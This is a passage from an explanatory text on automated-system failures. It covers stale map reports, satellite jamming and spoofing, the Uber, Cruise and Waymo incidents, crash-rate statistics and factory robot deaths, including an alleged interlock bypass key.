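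User reports can fill such gaps. When a driver reports a temporary hazard such as a crash, Google Maps asks other drivers to confirm it and normally removes the report if nobody does (McNeal, 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*). In October 2026, a fault left old reports on the map for hours or days. Outdated warnings send drivers on needless detours and may lead them to ignore later warnings.

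Automatic removal suits a crash on a busy road, because many drivers pass it and someone soon clears it. It would be dangerous for a collapsed bridge on a quiet road, where a correct report could expire before anyone is there to confirm it. Permanent changes therefore need a different procedure, in which the company investigates until it knows whether the report is correct. The "suggest an edit" feature seems to be meant for such changes, but judging from the Hickory resident's emails, a report can stay under review for a long time.

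Phones supply traffic data without anyone reporting it. If a hundred phones move along a stretch of road at 80 kilometres an hour, the road is open and traffic is flowing. If they slow to 10, there is probably a jam. Fifty phones on a parked coach could look much like a jam too, so a system has to distinguish the number of vehicles from the number of phones.

An empty road is harder to interpret. If an intact bridge is crossed by two phones a day on average, at random times, there is a 14 per cent chance that none will cross on a given day, so one empty day means little. The chance of an empty week is less than one in a million. Paxson's family alleges that Google should have used traffic data in this way to notice that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. The argument is reasonable if phones had regularly crossed it before the collapse. Without that earlier data, a missing bridge would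 look the same as a road that people don't use. Phones that repeatedly approached the creek and turned round would be a much clearer sign that the bridge was missing.

A false closure can also reduce the evidence needed to correct it. When an app diverts its users from an open road, the resulting lack of phones there appears to confirm that the road is closed. Other drivers may still be using the road normally, so checking for phones that pass straight through the supposed closure would help. On a road as busy as the A9, a few minutes of such data could reveal the error.

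As with photo labels, how much evidence a company should require before it marks a road as closed depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose 1,000 drivers a year use a small bridge and the detour takes 5 minutes. Marking the bridge closed when it is open wastes about 83 hours a year. Suppose also that if the bridge has collapsed and the map shows it as open, one driver in 1,000 goes over the edge and dies. Ignoring a single report with only a 10 per cent chance of being true would then lead to 0.1 expected deaths a year. Acting on the report would waste about 75 hours a year on average, and far less if somebody checks within a week, so it makes sense to close the bridge on the map first and check afterwards.

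A company should want better evidence before it marks a main road as closed than it needs for the bridge. If 20,000 drivers a day each lose 35 minutes, a false closure wastes more than 11,000 hours a day, and the diverted traffic may block an ambulance in a village. The company can usually get better evidence quickly because so many drivers carry phones on the road. If it used the same rule for both roads, it would close the bridge too slowly or the main road too quickly.

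### Jamming and spoofing

In the cases so far, the app's estimate of the driver's position was right or nearly right. Interference with satellite signals can make that estimate wrong even if every road on the map is correct.

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its location and the time. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, and can then work out how far away the satellite is:

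cτᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

Here τᵢ is the measured delay of the signal from satellite i, sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver's position has three coordinates, so with the clock error there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error that small changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

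Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals are so weak at ground level that a small transmitter nearby can jam them with noise on the same frequency. The receiver then loses its position or shows one that jumps around. This is fairly easy to notice if the device raises a clear alarm, but more dangerous if it switches without a clear warning to dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the last known point, speed and direction. A ship that travels at 10 knots for three hours with a heading error of 2 degrees ends up about one nautical mile off course. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 while navigating by dead reckoning without its crew's knowledge, although the cause was a loose antenna cable, not jamming.

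In spoofing, a transmitter sends false satellite signals that the receiver accepts as real. If it delays all of them by a millionth of a second, the receiver only gets the time wrong, because the extra delay goes into b. To move the displayed position, the transmitter has to change the delays by different amounts. The receiver then calculates a precise but wrong position, with no obvious error to trigger an alarm.

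Most navigators would be suspicious if their displayed position suddenly jumped two kilometres, but a slow drift is harder to detect. If a spoofer moves the displayed position by half a metre per second, after an hour the ship is 1.8 kilometres from where its screen shows it.

| Fault | Position | Map | What the user sees | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong map attribute | Right | Wrong | A normal route | Road signs or the road itself |
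| Jamming | Missing or unstable | Right | No position, or one that jumps | An alarm for a lost signal |
| Spoofing | Wrong but steady | Right | A normal position | Radar, water depth or landmarks |

Jamming and spoofing are usually deliberate, but they can endanger people who are not the target. Interference meant for a drone can also affect a passing ship whose crew are using their equipment normally. The crew need a second source of position that does not depend on satellites, rather than a better map. They also need a habit of comparing the two positions before the ship is close to shore.

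## Automated cars that detect a hazard and respond wrongly

An automated car has to work out from its own sensors what is on the road and how to respond, whereas a navigation app leaves that to a driver who can see the road. In two of the most thoroughly investigated crashes, the car detected a person several seconds before hitting her and still responded wrongly.

### The driving loop

An automated car repeats six steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect an object. Software classifies the object (as a vehicle or a pedestrian, for example), tracks it by linking its positions over time, and predicts where it will go. The software then plans a path that avoids it and sends commands to the steering and brakes.

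Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so an early error can affect the braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second. A person 45 metres ahead is 3 metres outside the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The car will reach the person's path in 3 seconds, by which time the person will have walked 4.5 metres and be in its way. The software can calculate the walking speed from two recent positions.

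Suppose the label changes from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" and the software treats the bicycle as a new object. It has only one position for the new object, which is not enough to calculate a speed. If it sets unknown speeds to zero, it predicts that the object will stay 3 metres outside the lane. The planning step then finds the lane clear and sends no command to the brakes.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

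A similar fault contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's records to reconstruct what the system did.

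The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v²/(2a)

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. The Volvo was doing about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. Police tests showed that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², so it could stop in about 22 metres. Rearranged as a = v²/(2d), the formula gives the steady braking needed to stop within a given distance. In the table, the labels and predicted paths come from the NTSB. Most of the distances and all the braking figures are calculated from the speeds the car recorded.

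| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Distance left (m) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 107 | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 99 | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 80 | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 74 | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | 72 to 52 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
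| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 50 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 48 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 28 | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 22 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 4 | Over 40 |

Until 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car could have stopped with less than half of its braking power. It did not brake for her because none of the system's predictions put her in the car's path. Every time the system changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do, but she was walking straight across it.

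The system also could not assign a pedestrian in the middle of a block the goal of crossing the road, though it could assign a vehicle the goal of following its lane. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did. Keeping her earlier positions when the label changed might therefore have been enough to prevent the crash.

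Uber had good reason to expect people to cross the road there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had trained the operators to watch for them.

### Why the car did not brake in the last second

The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Stopping in time then required braking harder than 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set for automatic braking. In such an emergency, the software delayed all braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

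Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a nonexistent hazard can cause a crash behind it. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Those crashes could have had many causes, but they show why engineers might want to avoid needless braking.

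After that one second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the crash, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car needed more than a second to reach its braking limit. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. With the Volvo's full braking power and no delay at all, the car could have barely stopped in time.

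The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by the British group Thatcham Research supports the finding. In that test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

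### The operator and Uber's oversight

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that while it was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no such activity.

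An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled 30 metres before braking and another 22 metres while stopping, leaving 22 metres to spare. The NTSB, which calculated more cautiously, also concluded that an attentive driver would have had enough time.

Uber's cameras could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. In the previous year, the company had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, which left one person to watch the road and record unusual events. Uber's automated driving division had no safety department or dedicated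 safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The operator helped cause the crash, but Uber had made her nearly the only protection against a known weakness in its software. Replacing her with a more careful operator would not have fixed that weakness.

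### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing nine months later. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict a pedestrian crossing the road at any point. It no longer held back emergency braking, and it braked even when braking could only soften an impact. Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Uber also put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

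In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is a weak test because engineers had studied that crash while repairing the software. Testing a medical model on the hospital that supplied its training data has a similar weakness.

The renewed driving also did not test the repairs under the original conditions. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. Uber reported no extra false alarms, but that may not hold at higher speeds.

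### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two firms' timelines and criticises the car's design.

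The woman stepped onto a crossing against the signal, walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi accelerated throughout because its software predicted she would be out of its lane in time. She was, but a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at nearly 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

About two seconds before that first impact, the taxi's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. The software did not take that possibility into account, and the taxi kept going. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

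She entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) and needed to brake at about 5.2 m/s² to stop in that distance, or harder if the brakes took time to respond. Exponent concluded that the taxi would have avoided her if it had started to brake when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The taxi sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph.

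A front wheel ran over the woman, and the taxi stopped within two seconds of the impact. But its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, which can be a sensible way to clear the lane after a minor knock. It started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body; otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

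Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but the design did not cover what happened. Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian in such a crash. Koopman replies that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. The staff have a point about the first second or so, because few drivers can predict where another car will throw someone. But a car doesn't need to predict that to stay still after hitting something. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

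The remote staff who monitored the taxis connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving. A rule that keeps the car stationary after any collision with a possible pedestrian would also have protected the woman, even with all three errors that Exponent identified. The rule would block some lanes after harmless bumps.

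### What Cruise told regulators

The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials on 3 October, knew about the dragging before those briefings. In meetings with the San Francisco mayor's office, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had moved again.

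According to the report, Cruise meant to play the full video and let the officials ask questions, but in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept them from seeing all of it clearly. The Department of Motor Vehicles says that Cruise showed it only part of the video and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. A forensic review could not establish which video the department saw. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the taxi hit the woman.

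The report is strong evidence of what employees knew, because it relies on messages from the time and its finding damages the company that paid for it. It is weaker evidence of what Cruise intended. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the officials. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that GM was also a client and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

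California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A federal recall followed, and Cruise shut down its public taxi service for a long time. The shutdown prevented a repeat of the crash, but it also meant no one could see whether a software repair would work in ordinary traffic.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo has had to repair its driverless taxis several times while they continued to carry passengers. In late 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 of them because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing or a stop arm out. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases by January, and schools in Atlanta nine. In one Austin case, a student was still in the road, according to a lawyer's letter quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens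 Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars by 17 November 2025. It later reported "material improvement", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's printed statements do not explain what the update changed in the software.

The fault recurred, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the agency's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), says that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

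These figures show that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have reduced how often incidents happened. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the update and 30 in the twelve months after it. Most would have come after the update, even though the monthly number had fallen from about seven to two or three. A fair comparison would also need to account for changes in the number of Waymo cars and in how closely schools were watching them.

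At least one later incident also involved human error. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings on a case in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better detection alone would not have prevented this. Waymo could require the car to remain stopped whenever its own cameras show a stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers, but a false detection could then leave the car blocking the road.

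### Closed freeways and flooded roads

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the cars had failed to recognise ramp closure signs and driven past them into planned roadworks, in some cases entering lanes where work was under way. At least 13 incidents had occurred since early April, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area.

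Waymo's first response was to restrict freeway driving. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes the planned repair as software that detects construction zones and avoids entering them. Geo News, also in June, says Waymo had already updated the software. Cars kept off freeways cannot repeat the error, so a lack of incidents during the restriction would not show whether the repair works. Useful evidence would come from cars that had returned to freeways and encountered closed ramps.

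A month earlier, Waymo had recalled about 3,800 cars because they could drive into flooded roads with higher speed limits. On 20 April, an empty car in San Antonio had slowed for a flooded road but entered it anyway. Waymo updated its maps with more restrictions for bad weather. That may keep cars away from places known to flood, but a car also has to recognise deep water on a road that has never flooded.

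### Comparing automated cars with human drivers

Calculating a crash rate from these incident counts requires the number of miles driven. A fair comparison with human drivers also requires similar roads, similar times of day, and the same definition of a crash. Companies may report every scrape from their automated cars, but many human drivers never report a scratched bumper. A comparison with actual traffic includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, and excluding them sets a higher standard for the automated cars.

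The number of crashes limits how precisely a crash rate can be estimated. In a hypothetical example, automated cars have 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.8 per million miles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.1. Comparable human drivers have two per million miles, well above that interval, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Fatal crashes are much rarer than other crashes. If human drivers have one per 100 million miles, automated cars that were exactly as dangerous would still have a 61 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers, automated cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

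Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Its chief safety officer cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, compared with about two dozen by Waymo. But there are far more human drivers, so the totals alone don't show which is safer, and Waymo's statement gave no rate for Austin. If, for example, human drivers met stopped school buses 5 million times a year, their violation rate would be 0.2 per cent. With 24 violations, Waymo's rate would be 0.1 per cent if its cars had met 24,000 stopped buses, but 0.4 per cent if they had met 6,000.

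The judgment of a single crash also depends on the comparison. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, while the company's peer-reviewed model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car did better than an attentive driver would have in the same situation, but a careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at the start of the day. By the stopping-distance formula, a car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

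A low average crash rate can also hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose that in 50 million miles the cars meet 500 closed freeway ramps and wrongly enter 13 of them, without hitting anyone. The crash rate stays the same, even though the cars made a dangerous mistake at one closed ramp in 38. The school bus violations would not appear in a crash rate either, because Waymo reported no collisions in them. Cars with the same software are also likely to repeat a mistake wherever the same situation arises. Regulators therefore need to know how often the cars meet each such situation and how often they respond wrongly, as well as the crash rate.

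## Factory robots that injure workers

The automated cars in Tempe and San Francisco responded wrongly, but they had sensors and software for detecting people, which most factory robots lack. *Working Safely with Robot Workers* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2016) describes most industrial robots as unaware of their surroundings. Factories therefore protect workers by keeping them away from a robot while it has power. Workers are in danger when they have to go near it anyway, usually to fix something.

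### Why a conventional robot hits people

An engineer programs a conventional robot arm by storing a series of positions, speeds and tool commands. The controller moves the joints from one position to the next and reads a few simple signals, such as a switch that closes when a part arrives. Nothing in the program represents a person. If someone is standing in the arm's path, the arm hits them at full speed, and the controller may detect only that a motor needs more force than usual.

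A robot arm that is standing still may be about to move, and it can injure a worker even when the sensor, the program and the arm all work as intended. In a hypothetical example, an arm loads metal sheets into a press, and its program holds it still until a sensor detects the next sheet. A sheet gets stuck just short of the sensor. A worker walks in, sees that the arm is still and pushes the sheet straight. The sensor then detects the sheet, and the arm swings round at 2 metres per second. If the worker's head is half a metre away, the arm reaches it in a quarter of a second, which is about how long a person takes to begin to react.

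Factories usually protect workers with a fence around the arm's reach and an interlock that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. For repairs, workers add a lockout, in which they switch off every source of energy, including compressed air and hydraulic pressure, and padlock the switches in the off position. Then they release any stored pressure, support anything that could fall, and try to start the machine to check that it stays off. Each worker fits a separate padlock and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is still inside.

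An interlock uses the gate's position as a proxy for whether anyone is near the robot. The proxy fails if someone climbs over the fence, or if a colleague closes the gate with someone inside. A lockout does not have this weakness, but it works only if people do it every time and isolate the right machines.

### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, died in Flat Rock on 25 January 1979. He was one of three operators of a five-storey storage system built by Litton Industries. One-ton carts with mechanical arms moved castings to and from the shelves. Williams climbed into the racks because the system was giving wrong stock readings, according to one account, or because it was fetching parts too slowly, according to another. A cart struck him from behind on the third level, and his colleagues found his body half an hour later.

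Williams's family sued Litton for negligent design and for failing to warn operators. A jury awarded $10 million in 1983, and the award later rose to $15 million. Litton then settled for an undisclosed sum without admitting negligence. It tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him enter the racks without a lockout. The Michigan courts rejected that claim because Litton had already settled, so their decision is little evidence of how much Ford was to blame. Litton and the family could both have been right, since either a lockout or a better-protected system might have saved him.

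In July 1981, a robot killed Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Many accounts, including one by the news agency UPI that December, wrongly call him the first person killed by a robot, but Williams had died more than two years earlier. Urada had jumped over a barrier to check a faulty robot. Opening the barrier would have cut the power. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. Other workers did not know how to stop it.

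The regional labour bureau concluded that workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that the machines were not regulated enough. The plant removed the robot that killed Urada and put man-high fences around the other two. This was sensible because people who cannot easily jump over a fence have to use the gate, where the interlock works.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a later death as the first publicly documented one involving a robot in the United States, although newspapers had already covered the Williams verdict. The researchers may not have counted Ford's carts as robots. Later occupational safety research dates the first American case to 1979.

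### Why repair work gets around the protection

In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered a robot station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot suddenly restarted and crushed her. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited Ajin and two staffing agencies for 27 violations, with $2.5 million in fines, according to its *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). If all four workers had locked the robot's power switch off with their own padlocks, clearing the fault could not have restarted it.

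Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan parts plant, died after she entered a robot work zone in July 2015 to realign a trailer hitch part. Her husband sued Prodomax Automation, the company that built the assembly lines. Bloomberg Law's *Man whose wife was killed by factory robot settles mid trial* reports that the two sides settled confidentially halfway through the trial, so the jury never decided whether the design was at fault.

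Neither woman was there to do the robot's ordinary work. A line that runs well needs nobody inside the fence, so people tend to go in when something has gone wrong and the machine may be halfway through a movement. They are also under pressure to work quickly. Suppose a line jams six times in an eight-hour shift, and each jam takes a minute to clear. If the lockout and restart add 20 minutes each time, the line loses about two hours a shift, compared with six minutes if workers reach in without a lockout. Managers who are behind on engine production and workers who are tired of locking out the machine then have the same reason to skip the procedure.

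More training does not remove that reason. Fixing whatever causes the jams would help more, as would moving the sensor so that a worker can clear it from outside the fence. Cleaning poses a similar problem if a nozzle or gripper needs wiping several times a shift.

Some jobs require a robot to be powered and moving, such as teaching an arm a new position or finding a noise that occurs only in motion. For these jobs, robots have a manual mode, which typically limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second and moves it only while the technician holds a switch. At that speed, an arm half a metre away takes two seconds to reach the technician, instead of a quarter of a second. But this mode slows only that robot, and the machine beside it may still be running automatically.

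A robot injured an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas in 2021, according to a report by the news site The Information based on two unnamed witnesses (Fortune, 2023). The engineer was working on three robots and did not realise that only two of them were off. The third pinned the engineer against a surface, drawing blood from the back and arm, until a colleague pressed an emergency stop. Trying to start all three robots before beginning work would probably have revealed the mistake.

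Other factory machines pose the same hazard as robots. White (2026) reports in *One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr* that a press at a Ford transmission plant in Ohio killed Gregory Knopf, a 64-year-old pipe fitter, when it activated during maintenance in March 2026. A press can move in far fewer ways than a robot arm, but it is just as dangerous to someone who believes it has no power.

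### Ronald Adams and the alleged bypass key

Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 at the carmaker Stellantis's Dundee Engine Complex in Michigan, where he had worked for about two decades. ClickOnDetroit's *Fatal accident at Stellantis Dundee Engine Plant claims life of worker* (2025) reports that the accident happened just before 1:30 a.m., according to the sheriff's office.

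Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian press report, retells the fullest account of the court documents, which comes from the Detroit News. The plant was preparing to build a new four-cylinder engine. Adams was repairing a large industrial washer for engine parts, while a robotic arm carried parts to and from it. Other reports call the arm a gantry, a robot that hangs from overhead rails. Two colleagues left him working alone when they took a break. One returned a few minutes later and found him trapped between the arm and a conveyor. An electrician had to help raise the arm. The medical examiner attributed his death to crushing injuries and "traumatic asphyxia", meaning pressure on his body had stopped him breathing.

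His widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams, alleges in a lawsuit that the plant lacked proper guards and safe working procedures. Her main allegation is that somebody had used a special key to bypass the washer's safety mechanism electronically. This would have let Adams reach the washer while the surrounding equipment, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail* also reports the alleged bypass and gives the key's nickname, "cheater key".

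Such a key defeats an interlock by giving it a false signal. A gate switch often has two parts, one on the gate and one on the frame, and the machine can run only when they are together. If someone puts a spare gate part into the switch on the frame, the interlock still works, but the controls register the gate as closed even when it is open.

Two days before the accident, a worker had also reported that the robot system moved while in test mode. If the report is right, there may have been a second fault. The bypass alone would not have moved the arm, and an unexpected movement would have been much less dangerous with nobody inside. Investigators would need to find out whether the same fault caused the movement that killed Adams or whether it was an ordinary cycle that began when some signal changed.

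Fives Cinetic, which the lawsuit names as the washer's supplier, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had used "safe work procedures". This is plausible, because a full lockout would have removed power from both the arm and the washer, whatever the key did. But it is not a complete defence, because a supplier can often foresee that people will bypass an interlock, and can make the switch harder to bypass or the machine easier to repair safely. How strong the defence is depends on what Fives Cinetic supplied, who changed it afterwards, and what instructions the company gave.

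Workers have made further claims to the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet that has campaigned over Adams's death with a workers' group that is running its own inquiry. According to White, they said that bypass keys had circulated in the plant and that managers ordered workers to return them after Adams died. They also said that nobody had updated the signs showing where to lock out the machines after the plant moved the gantry. If that is true, a worker could have followed the posted instructions and still left the gantry live, which would weaken any argument that Adams should have followed procedure.

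Someone with access to the plant's records needs to check these claims. The gantry's fault history might show which signal set it moving, but White reports that the plant has since restarted the control boards and that the data may be lost. The keys would be easier to investigate, because inspectors could ask who made them, who issued them and how many were returned. Adams's lawyer told the Detroit News that there is no evidence that Adams was the one who used the key.

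The judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the lawsuit. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish any of the allegations. A company spokesperson, quoted by ClubAlfa, said that employee safety is "at the forefront of every decision we make".

Michigan's workplace safety agency had published no findings by July 2026, more than 15 months after the death. It told the World Socialist Web Site only that the "case remains open", according to *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026). The agency had earlier explained that investigations can take longer when investigators need legal or administrative steps to obtain information. That explanation was general and named nobody, so it does not support White's conclusion from it that Stellantis, the union or both probably refused to cooperate. The public evidence so far establishes that the arm crushed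 Adams during a repair, but not why it moved or who had disabled the protection.

### Counting deaths and injuries

The best American count comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, by Layne (2023) of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths, or about three every two years. *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, in Safety+Health, reports that a robot struck the worker in 78 per cent of these cases, often during maintenance. Stationary robots accounted for 83 per cent of the deaths. Nearly half of the deaths were in the Midwest, which NIOSH attributes to car manufacturers' use of robots in Michigan and Ohio.

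Deaths during maintenance are more striking because people spend so little time on it. If, for example, maintenance made up 5 per cent of the hours people worked near robots but 60 per cent of the deaths, an hour of maintenance would be nearly 30 times as deadly as an hour of other work. The true ratio is unknown because nobody appears to have published the real hours.

Robots cause a very small share of deaths at work. White quotes a US Department of Labor figure of 5,070 workers killed on the job in 2024. As with automated cars, a count of robot deaths means little without a measure of how much robots are used. Worldwide sales of industrial robots grew by an average of 17 per cent a year between 2010 and 2014, according to figures cited by Murashov and colleagues. If the number of deaths stayed steady during that growth, the risk per robot could have been falling.

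The count also depends on the definition. EHS Today reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a period two years longer. The earlier figure came from keyword searches, so it may include cases in which a robot was present but played little part. Layne's lower count could also reflect a narrower definition of a robot. The two totals therefore don't show a decline in deaths.

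Injuries are even harder to count. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* explains that robot-related injuries have no standard codes and that injury records lack detail on how the accidents happened. A clerk might record a crushed hand under "machinery" without mentioning a robot. No newer national total seems to have replaced Layne's. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, updated October 2026) still cites that study, so the best American figures stop before robots that share space with people became common.

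South Korea has better figures for injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators, or about 34 a year. Of these, 355 (96 per cent) were in manufacturing, mostly because that sector had 89 per cent of the country's industrial robots. The Korean total covers only injuries to operators, so it cannot be compared with Layne's count of deaths among all workers.

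### How far away a robot has to stop

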